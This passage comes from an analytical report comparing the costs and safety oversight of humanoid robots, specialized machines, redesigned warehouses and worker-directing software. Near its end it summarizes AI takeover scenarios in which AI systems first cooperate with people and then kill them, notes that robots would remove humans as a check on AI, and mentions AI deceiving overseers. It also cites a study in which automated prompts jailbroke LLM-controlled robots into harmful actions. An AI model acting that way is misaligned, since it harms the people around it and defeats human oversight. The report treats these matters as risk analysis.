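Where volume is high and variety is low, a specialized machine or a redesigned building is usually cheapest. Specialized machines are often faster and have a low variable cost. In parcel sorting, for example, The Robot Report puts the best humanoid demonstrations at around 1,000 picks an hour and specialized robots at between 1,300 and nearly 3,000. Robotera's 1,200 would be closer to the specialized range but still below it.

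Redesign needs the most volume. Amazon's automation team expected to save about 30 cents an item. A broker's estimate in FNArena (2025), evidently for Amazon, puts the saving at $0.60 to $1.20 a unit, out of a fulfillment cost of about $3. If a rebuilt warehouse costs an extra $100 million and lasts an assumed ten years, it adds $10 million a year in fixed costs. It then breaks even at 33 million items a year if it saves 30 cents on each, and at about 8 million if it saves $1.20. Orders can fall short of the volume needed, as they did at three of Kroger's centers.

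People are usually cheapest where volume is low and variety is high, as in a small shop. A clerk who can already stock drinks needs a few minutes of instruction to wipe tables. The fixed cost of a specialized machine has to be recovered on one kind of task, and twenty small chores would need up to twenty machines, most of them idle. A robot with general software can switch tasks without a new body, but it still has to be set up for each one, and at Siemens two weeks were not enough for a single task.

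Software also suits small sites because its fixed cost is low. An ordering kiosk or phone app can pay for itself in a restaurant with too few orders to keep a bowl machine busy. But software can only take over work that involves no physical handling, perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the hours.

Old buildings raise the fixed cost of anything bolted to the floor, partly because of leases. If the warehouse in the example has five years left on its lease, it has to recover the $1.75 million in half the time. This raises the specialized machine's fixed cost to $425,000 a year and its break-even with the worker from 1.04 million totes to about 1.8 million. The humanoid's rent stays the same, so this is its strongest case, but any robot that can roll in and out, such as Stretch or OP1, has the same advantage. A humanoid therefore has a cost advantage only where the building is old, there is enough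 work to fill two shifts, and a wheeled robot can't do the job.

### Cheaper and busier humanoids

A humanoid maker could reply that mass production should make humanoids far cheaper than these calculations assume, and that a robot that does several jobs has fewer idle hours than the single-job robot used here.

Most forecasters expect humanoid prices to fall, but by very different amounts. The investment bank William Blair estimates that a humanoid costs about $100,000 now and will cost $20,000 to $30,000 once produced at scale. The research firm IDTechEx expects the average price to drop from about $114,700 in 2024 to around $37,000 by 2030, according to EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output*. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* forecasts a much slower decline, from about $150,000 in 2028 to $50,000 in 2050, or as little as $15,000 in lower-income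 countries. Some of the disagreement probably comes from averaging small, simple robots with large ones.

If a humanoid cost $25,000, as optimists predict, and Agility's fees for Digit 5 stayed at $20,000 for setup and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, the fixed cost in the example would be $45,000 a year. The robot would break even with the worker at about 205,000 totes a year, roughly one full-time job. The specialized machine would need to handle about 2.6 million totes a year to be cheaper than the humanoid, twice as many as before. Even at half human speed, the humanoid would be cheaper than the worker if it ran for two shifts.

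So the argument about price is a good one, and it supports Bank of America's view, reported by Fortune (2026), that humanoids will make economic sense before they fully match human ability. In this example, though, that view does not hold at today's rent, because a half-speed robot never pays off.

In the $25,000 case, software and maintenance make up four fifths of the yearly cost, so a cheaper robot would save little. The think tank RethinkX predicts that humanoid labor will cost less than $1 an hour before 2035. Agility's service fee alone comes to almost $6 an hour over two shifts, so it would have to fall by more than 80 percent to meet that prediction, even if the robot were free. Wear could instead raise maintenance costs, since Roland Berger reports that advanced robotic hands currently last less than a year in volume use.

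A humanoid's cost also depends on where its parts come from. Analysts at Morgan Stanley estimated that the materials for one humanoid cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them, according to J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *Robotics*. American buyers may not get the lower price. 中金在线 reports that the Trump administration has found that imported robots may threaten national security, a finding that could lead to tariffs.

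Cheaper parts would also help the humanoid's competitors. Actuators, the motor units that move the joints, account for over half the cost of building a humanoid, according to William Blair. A wheeled robot with the same arms needs fewer actuators and can use the same cameras and AI models. Mass production therefore strengthens the case for general-purpose robots more than the case for legs.

The idea of filling idle hours is also easy to test with the formula. Imagine a site with many small jobs, each equal to moving 100,000 totes a year, or 1,000 hours of work. A robot that works at human speed saves $22,000 on each job, after the 3 cents a tote for help. If each job needs its own $25,000 setup, spread over five years, the net saving is $17,000. The number of jobs that would cover the rent is

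$102,000 / ($22,000 − $5,000) = 6

Six jobs take 6,000 hours, leaving the robot only 240 spare hours in a year of working two shifts a day. At a price of $25,000, three jobs would be enough, so lower prices and more tasks reinforce each other.

Jobs that share a robot also can't overlap. A restaurant needs its fryer, counter and tables looked after in the same lunch hour, so a robot that is free only in the afternoon doesn't help. Sharing works better in warehouses and factories, where a manager can move some work to the night. Roland Berger gives the example of a humanoid that loads a machine on one shift and moves to the logistics area on the next.

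There is little evidence yet that customers use humanoids this way. Digit moves totes at GXO, and AgiBot gave each of its six shop robots a narrow role. Roland Berger is optimistic about humanoids, but it says the main reason to use them for simple jobs such as carrying boxes is often to develop the technology, not to save money. Its web page *Humanoid robots* (2026) adds that there are "only very few productive use cases" today.

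### What Chinese humanoids cost and what buyers do with them

Some humanoids already sell for the prices that forecasters expect in the 2030s. The Chinese maker Unitree has an average selling price of about $25,000 and a gross margin of roughly 60 percent, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). At that margin, each robot costs about $10,000 to make. J.P. Morgan Private Bank puts the cheapest humanoids at $5,000 to $10,000.

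Low-cost humanoids can't do Digit's job at a tenth of the price. J.P. Morgan Private Bank notes that they look impressive in demonstrations but have limited dexterity, mobility, battery life and autonomy elsewhere. Many of the performances that make headlines rely on programmed movements or remote control. The robots that do better in factory pilots are more expensive and still often need help when conditions change. Roland Berger's forecast for 2035 similarly distinguishes entry-level robots of 30 to 40 kilograms for simple tasks, at $8,000 to $10,000, from full-sized ones at two to three times that price.

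Production is growing quickly. Roland Berger counts about 15,000 humanoids made in China in 2025 and about 500 in North America. J.P. Morgan Private Bank expects the three leading Chinese makers to build more than 100,000 in 2026, about five times as many as in 2025. That implies they made around 20,000 in 2025, more than Roland Berger counts for the whole country, so the two firms probably define a humanoid differently.

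Alex Zhou estimates that only a few thousand of the humanoids installed in 2025 were doing practical work, and that most of the others went to entertainment. Entertainment is a real market, since a robot that draws a crowd at a tourist site can earn back $25,000. But a warehouse manager can learn very little from these sales, except that the makers are getting practice at building robots cheaply.

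Parcel sorting is an exception. According to 虎嗅网, Robotera had around a hundred robots in more than ten Chinese logistics centers by the end of May 2026, and some ran two shifts a day, or three at peak times. That is less than 1 percent of the humanoids China made in 2025.

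## What each path means for safety oversight

Safety oversight means checking a machine before people work near it and being able to stop it when something goes wrong. Workers, owners and government inspectors share this job, and how hard it is depends a great deal on how a company has automated the work.

### Stopping a machine, a building or an instruction

Specialized machines mostly hurt people by moving. An arm can hit somebody or crush a hand against a frame, and a fryer arm can splash hot oil. Anyone nearby can press the emergency stop. An open gate, or a sensor that detects a person or a fault, can also trigger an automatic halt called a protective stop. The brakes then lock the joints, and an arm on a fixed or heavy base stays where it is. The oil is still hot, though, and a suction gripper may drop its box if it loses power. An inspector can check nearly all of this before the machine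 starts work, by measuring how far the arm reaches and how long it takes to stop, and by opening the gate during a test run to check that it stops.

A rebuilt warehouse keeps people away from most of its machines. The workers at risk are the technicians who go in to repair them and the pickers who repeat the same movement all day. Fires, like the one at Ocado's Andover warehouse, are rarer but more dangerous. A control room can halt one robot or the whole floor, but halting the floor stops every order in the building, so the people in charge have a reason to wait too long. Inspectors can check the sprinklers, smoke detectors, exits and gates in advance, and these will probably be in the same places a year later.

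Software that directs workers injures people through the tasks it assigns and the pace it sets, rather than through moving parts. Workers can refuse its instructions if their jobs are secure enough, and a manager can switch it off and run the rest of the shift without it. Inspectors have no safety fence to check. Injury records exist only after someone is hurt, so inspectors also have to read the quotas and instructions.

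A humanoid has moving arms like a specialized machine, but its body can topple over. An emergency stop makes other robots safe but can cause a humanoid to fall.

### Why a fence is easy to certify

Certifying a machine means showing that it meets a safety standard. It starts with a risk assessment, in which engineers list the ways the machine could hurt somebody, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, and reduce the worst. The list is short for a machine with one job in one place, because its designers know its loads, speeds and reach. A fence shortens the list further, leaving mainly the question of whether anybody can be inside while the machine is running.

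A robot arm behind a gate relies on a safety function, in which a switch detects an open gate and a circuit stops the arm. Manufacturers know how often switches and relays fail, so engineers can calculate how often the whole function will fail. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, typically requires such functions to have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. For a robot working 20 hours a day, six days a week, or 6,240 hours a year, that is less than one dangerous failure in 160 years.

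The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition of ISO 10218 in 2025. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists the main changes, including separate requirements for two classes of robot and rules on cybersecurity and on robots that share a space with people. The two parts of the standard grew from 122 pages to 318, and the United States adopted them as its national standard the same year, according to ANSI.

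A robot without a fence has two accepted ways to work near people. It can keep its distance by slowing and then stopping as someone approaches, or it can limit its force so that a bump stays below the level that causes pain. Both methods are harder to check than a gate because they depend on sensors, speeds and the part of the body the robot touches. Engineers developed them for robot arms that stay in place when they stop.

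### A robot that falls when it stops

Nearly all robot safety standards assume a base that is fixed or stays upright without active balancing, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), written for a study group of IEEE, the engineers' association. A humanoid, however, can fall even with every joint locked. Most standards also require that stopping a robot create no new hazards, but a walking robot may have to take another step or swing an arm to stop without falling.

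The study group offers a scale of stopping behavior as an example of how a future standard could classify robots.

| Level | What the robot does in an emergency |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts all power at once |
| 1 | Brakes its joints to drain the energy of its movement |
| 2 | Curls up to take up less space, whatever is around it |
| 3 | Looks at its surroundings and moves to a safe position |
| 4 | Always works in a pose from which a collapse would endanger nobody |

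Digit 5's planned squat is roughly level 2, or level 3 if the robot accounts for who is nearby. Both levels require a working computer and motors, but one reason people press emergency stops is that the computer has malfunctioned. The study group therefore adds a version of level 3 in which the joints keep enough power for the maneuver after the main supply fails.

Falling also changes how much room a robot needs. As an illustration, Prather and Keller suggest a safe zone with a radius equal to the robot's height. For the current Digit, which is about 1.75 meters tall, the zone would cover:

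π × 1.75² = about 9.6 square meters

A person who is walking toward the robot also keeps moving while it stops. A cautious estimate of the distance they close between them is:

distance = (person's speed + robot's speed) × time the robot needs to become safe

Suppose a person and a robot approach each other, the person at 1.6 meters a second and the robot at 1. A wheeled robot that stops in half a second needs 1.3 meters of clearance. A humanoid that takes two seconds to halt, put down its load and squat needs 5.2 meters, or about 7 with room for a fall. Two seconds is an assumption, and a faster squat would shorten the distance a lot. But somebody is nearly always within seven meters in a convenience store, so a humanoid that kept this distance would hardly ever move.

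Limiting force doesn't solve the problem either. The standard that sets the pain limits covers only single robot arms, and Prather and Keller say nobody knows how to apply the limits to humanoids. The average humanoid in the database they used weighs 66 kilograms, and Digit 5 will weigh about twice that.

Proposed tests would have a humanoid resist pushes, carry loads over uneven ground or fall on purpose, but no standards body had published a test method for humanoids when these tests were proposed. A manufacturer therefore has to use its own methods to prove that its robot is safe enough.

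Still, workplaces accept machines that can kill. Forklifts tip over and run into people, and they are involved in dozens of American worker deaths each year, yet warehouses use them with trained drivers and marked lanes. Prather and Keller recommend gaining experience with humanoids around people before every standard is ready. That seems reasonable for trained workers who know which robots can fall. It is much harder to justify with customers, who haven't agreed to the risk and may have a toddler with them.

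### Standards and laws in late 2026

BSI, the British standards body, has published the case for a new standard. The existing standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of robots moving around, and the standard for service robots excludes industrial sites. ISO is working on drafts to fill these gaps.

| Standard | What it covers | Stage |
|---|---|---|
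| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | New edition published in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Robots that balance actively, in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft, mid-2026 |
| ISO draft for other industrial mobile robots | Robots that move around but don't need to balance | Working draft |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, including those in commercial use | Final draft of second edition, mid-2026 |

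Humanoid makers are waiting for the safety standard ISO 25785-1. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, gives July 2025 as the start of a three-year timeline, so the standard should be ready around mid-2028. Customers are due to receive Agility's Digit 5, which is designed to work without a fence, before then, in 2027. A second part of the standard, on how to install such robots safely, will follow separately.

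The draft also has a narrow scope, which excludes places open to the public, freezers, special hygiene requirements and robots that a person steers the whole time. It would probably cover a humanoid in a stockroom, but one on the shop floor would fall outside it, and one in a restaurant kitchen would still need separate hygiene rules. Shops and restaurants will have to rely mainly on the new edition of ISO 13482, which, according to ISO, sets conditions for physical contact between robots and people.

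Robots on wheels don't have a finished international standard either. The United States has a national one, R15.08, which Prather and Keller describe as the only safety standard that doesn't exclude legged robots. But it treats instability as the result of a payload that is too heavy or too far from the base, which suits a wheeled arm like Stretch much better than a robot that takes steps.

These standards are mostly voluntary in the United States. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, has no rules specific to robots. It applies general ones, such as the duties to guard dangerous machinery and to cut off a machine's energy before anybody services it. With a humanoid, somebody has to sit the robot down or support it before cutting its power.

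Where no specific rule applies, OSHA can use the General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious harm, according to OSHA's *Warehousing*. An employer could argue that a hazard peculiar to a new kind of robot was not yet recognized. A published standard describing the hazard would weaken that defense. OSHA's technical manual already has a chapter on robots, and the law firm Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots* explains that the manual is not a rule but that OSHA may use it to support a citation.

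New federal rules look distant. On November 23, 2026, NIOSH, the federal workplace safety research institute, asked the public eight questions about humanoids, including which hazards matter most and what tests would show that the robots are safe in realistic conditions. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that the request proposes no rules and that comments are open until February 22, 2027. GXO's next two Digit sites should open at about the time comments close. Some local governments are moving sooner. Occupational Health & Safety's *San Mateo County Advances Worker Protections for Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes a California proposal that would require businesses to choose among three remedies for workers whom robots displace.

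The European Union is stricter. Its Machinery Regulation will apply from January 20, 2027, and also covers Northern Ireland, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper. Manufacturers can still assess most machines themselves, but according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), an outside body must assess six high-risk categories, including machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) adds that makers of self-evolving machines must log safety-related decisions and ensure that a person can intervene.

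Much will depend on how regulators interpret those words. A robot's picking model usually stops learning before the robot ships and may not control any safety function, so the maker could probably assess it in-house. But if a learned controller keeps a humanoid upright, it is hard to argue that the controller has nothing to do with safety.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that since July 27, 2026, the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery belong in the EU's Machinery Regulation instead of its AI Act. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write them in, more than a year and a half after the regulation starts to apply. Until then, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), manufacturers can rely on standards developed for the AI Act and must base their risk assessments on current technical knowledge. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not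 mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. This is a fair point, although the general duty to build a safe machine applies throughout.

China, where most humanoids come from, plans to set at least 100 standards for humanoids by 2028. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) says the draft plan covers safety, ability tests and a unique identifier for each robot. The identifier would help investigators trace a robot's maker and software after an accident.

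### Tasks that nobody listed in advance

A bowl-making machine has a fixed set of movements, and an engineer can test them all. A vision-language-action model accepts a written instruction, and nobody can list every instruction a shopkeeper might give or every scene the cameras might record. Take a shop with 2,000 products, each lying in one of ten positions, under five kinds of light, with a customer standing in one of five places:

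2,000 × 10 × 5 × 5 = 500,000 cases

Testing one pick in every case, at a minute each, would take nearly a year without a break. Prather and Keller also conclude that exhaustive balance testing is impractical because there are too many combinations to list. They add that nobody has proved that a humanoid that passes a fixed set of tests will do as well at real work.

Published evaluations suggest that this gap is wide. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) took models that succeeded at about 95 percent of simulated tasks and changed details such as the camera angle and the robot's starting position. Success fell below 30 percent in some conditions. A failed pick isn't necessarily dangerous, but an inspector who had seen only the first result would have greatly overestimated the robot's reliability.

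*SafeAgentBench* (2024) tested whether models refuse hazardous household tasks in simulation, and the most cautious system refused only about 10 percent of them. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey et al., 2024) describes an automated prompting method that got three language-model systems, including a Unitree robot dog and a wheeled robot, to take harmful actions, often in every attempt. Both papers tested models that are now old. Newer ones may refuse more often, but a buyer can't assume so without testing the robot itself.

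There is also evidence that training helps. *SafeVLA* (2025) penalized a simulated robot for unsafe behavior during training and cut a measure of that behavior by about 84 percent, with no loss of task success. Google DeepMind's *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) tested written rules, such as telling a model to keep flammable things away from heat. With the best set of rules, a model agreed with human judgments about 84 percent of the time. However, the model only answered questions about situations and did not control a robot. One wrong answer in six would also be unacceptable for a safety function that is allowed to fail only once in a million hours.

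Updates make the problem worse because a maker can change a robot's behavior overnight, after an inspector has approved it. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a machine runs for *n* hours without a dangerous failure, its failure rate is probably below 3 / *n* per hour. To show by experience alone that the rate is below one in a million hours, a maker needs three million hours without a dangerous failure. Agility has reported a little over 65,000 operating hours for all its robots. Even if there were no dangerous failures in that time, it would support only a claim of less than one in about 22,000 hours.

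A fleet of 1,000 Digit robots working two shifts could collect three million hours in about six months. If Agility then changed the software that keeps the robot balanced, it would, strictly speaking, have to start counting hours again. This problem doesn't arise with a gate switch, because the same switch has worked in thousands of other machines and software updates don't change it. Makers of learned controllers can test much faster in simulation than with a real fleet, but the results are only as good as the simulation's match with a real floor.

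Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan and that creates a new hazard can count as a "substantial modification", and whoever makes the change then takes on the manufacturer's duties. An update that the manufacturer planned might not count.

The most practical way to oversee a robot run by a learned model is to keep the model separate from the safety functions. The model proposes a movement, and a simple controller blocks it if the arm would go too fast, push too hard or leave its zone. An inspector can then check the controller without having to understand the model. This works well for a fixed or wheeled robot, which stands still when a movement is blocked. It works less well for a humanoid, which may need to move fast to stay upright. The choice of body therefore matters more to safety when a learned model controls the robot.

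A separate controller that limits a robot's force and speed can't catch every kind of mistake, whether or not the robot has a human-like body. A robot arm can put peanuts in an allergic customer's salad while staying within those limits. Restaurants would still need a person, a barcode check or a locked dispenser to prevent that.

### Hacked robots and import rules

Research on humanoid safety has concentrated on collisions and falls. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity. That is a problem because robots can be hacked. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless setup of several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including humanoids. Somebody nearby could take full control of a robot,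 and an infected robot could pass the attack to others in range. Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes. The same month, the security company Alias Robotics reported that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent data about itself to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its owner.

A hacker who takes over a fenced arm can ruin goods and break equipment. But if an electrical circuit connects the gate switch directly to the motors, the arm still stops when somebody opens the gate. A robot without a fence relies on cameras and software to keep people safe, so a hacker who controls the software may control the protection too. Remote operators, such as those who rescue Telexistence's arms, need a permanent connection to the robot, and an intruder could use it too. In a redesigned building, one intrusion can affect every machine on the site. An attacker who took over an AI manager could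 send hundreds of workers to the wrong places and read the data the system keeps on them, but would have no motors to control.

On July 28, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new models of foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" from the approval they need for sale in the United States. The FCC (2026) mainly cited dependence on foreign suppliers and the danger that somebody could spy through the robots or take them over remotely. Robots already approved can stay on sale, and the Department of War can exempt models it finds acceptable. Quartz (2026) describes the rule as aimed at China, and Black notes that China shipped more than 97 percent of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026. The rule depends on where a robot is made, however. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains that a robot needs at least 65 percent domestic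 content to avoid the ban, rising to 75 percent in 2029, so the ban also covers American companies that build their robots in China.

The FCC's ban on new foreign-made robots exempts industrial arms and stationary robots, according to Humanoid Guide's *FCC humanoid robot ban blocks future foreign made models*. But the definition in Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* covers autonomous mobile robots as well as humanoids. A restaurant could still buy a new foreign-made fryer arm, but probably not a new Chinese model of tray robot.

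The rule reduces the risk that a foreign government forces a maker to misuse its robots. It does little about careless software, since an American robot with the same flaw as Unitree's would pass. To judge whether a robot is secure, a buyer has to ask who can update it, who can connect to it and whether it can still stop safely when disconnected from its network.

### Would AI still need people?

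Some AI researchers worry about a larger loss of control. An AI system today can write a program or send an email by itself, but it needs a person to move a box, repair a power line or replace a broken server. That person can refuse, ask questions or call the police. A general-purpose robot that could do most physical jobs, including building and repairing other robots, would remove this check. An AI system with harmful goals, or a small group of people who controlled the robots, could then act without anyone else's cooperation.

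In one of the two endings of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI systems cooperate with people while a robot economy grows, then kill them once humans are no longer useful. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes a slower danger that doesn't require hostile AI. Governments and companies take account of ordinary people partly because they depend on people's work and taxes, and that reason weakens as machines replace workers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, warns that human leaders could seize power using machines that might obey them, whereas past coups have needed many soldiers and officials to go along.

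On this argument, specialized machines are safer because people still have to do part of the work. A dishwasher can't load itself, and Amazon's picking arms leave many items for people to pick. Fryers and truck unloaders also can't switch to a different job on their own, even as a group. By the same reasoning, human staff provide the strongest protection.

An AI system can get physical work done without a robot body by hiring people. Luna found two clerks, wrote their instructions and paid for a mural. Davidson and Hadshar, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), expect AI that directs human workers to come before fully automated factories and think it could raise physical output perhaps tenfold. Luna's clerks could still refuse, so people remain a check on what the AI does, but the check is weaker if each worker sees only a small step and can't tell what it is for.

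Redesigned systems also concentrate power. Symbotic's machines already ship more than eight million cases a day, while a thousand humanoids that each moved 100 totes an hour for 20 hours a day would move two million totes. Someone who gained control of the software in Walmart's regional centers could therefore interrupt far more of the food supply than someone who stole a thousand humanoids, although the centers can only handle cases.

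Humanoids are also slow, and people can see them. They need factories, spare parts and chargers, all of which a government can count. Suppose a million of them worked 120 hours a week at half human speed:

1,000,000 × 120 × 0.5 / 40 = 1.5 million full-time jobs

That is about 1 percent of American employment, and the three leading Chinese makers were expected to build only a little over 100,000 robots in 2026. Proponents answer that they are worried about a later world in which robots build robots and their numbers grow quickly. The calculation doesn't refute that, but it suggests there would be time to notice such growth.

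The argument also applies better to general-purpose robots as a whole than to humanoids alone. A wheeled robot with two arms and a good AI model could do most of the same work, so restricting legged robots would achieve little. Keeping people necessary also means that somebody has to go on doing the lifting and frying that injure people now. Limiting who can update or command a large fleet, and giving people on site a way to stop it, would address much of the worry while still letting robots take the worst jobs. These measures would help less against an AI system that could persuade or deceive those people.

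The table compares the paths on the main oversight questions.

| | Specialized machine | Redesigned building | Software that directs people | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main hazard | Moving arm, hot oil, dropped load | Fire, repairs among machines, repetitive work | Unsafe pace or instruction | Falls and moving arms |
| Who can stop it | Anyone near the stop button | Control room, or staff in one zone | Worker by refusing, manager by switching it off | Anyone near the stop button |
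| What happens when it stops | Arm holds still | Orders wait | People carry on under a manager | It may fall unless it can squat first |
| What an inspector can check in advance | Reach, stopping time, gate | Sprinklers, detectors, exits, gates | Written quotas, power to override | The fence, but balance has no standard test |
| Main rules in late 2026 | ISO 10218 | Machine standards and fire codes | Quota and automated-decision laws | ISO 25785-1, still a draft |
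| Effect of a learned model | Separate limits still work | Separate limits still work | Instructions are harder to predict | Limits can interfere with balance |
| What a hacker could reach | Mostly the fenced area | The whole site | Every worker it directs | Anywhere the robot can walk |
| Where people are still necessary | Loading, exceptions, repairs | Exceptions, repairs, much of the picking | All the handling | Exceptions and repairs, perhaps fewer later |
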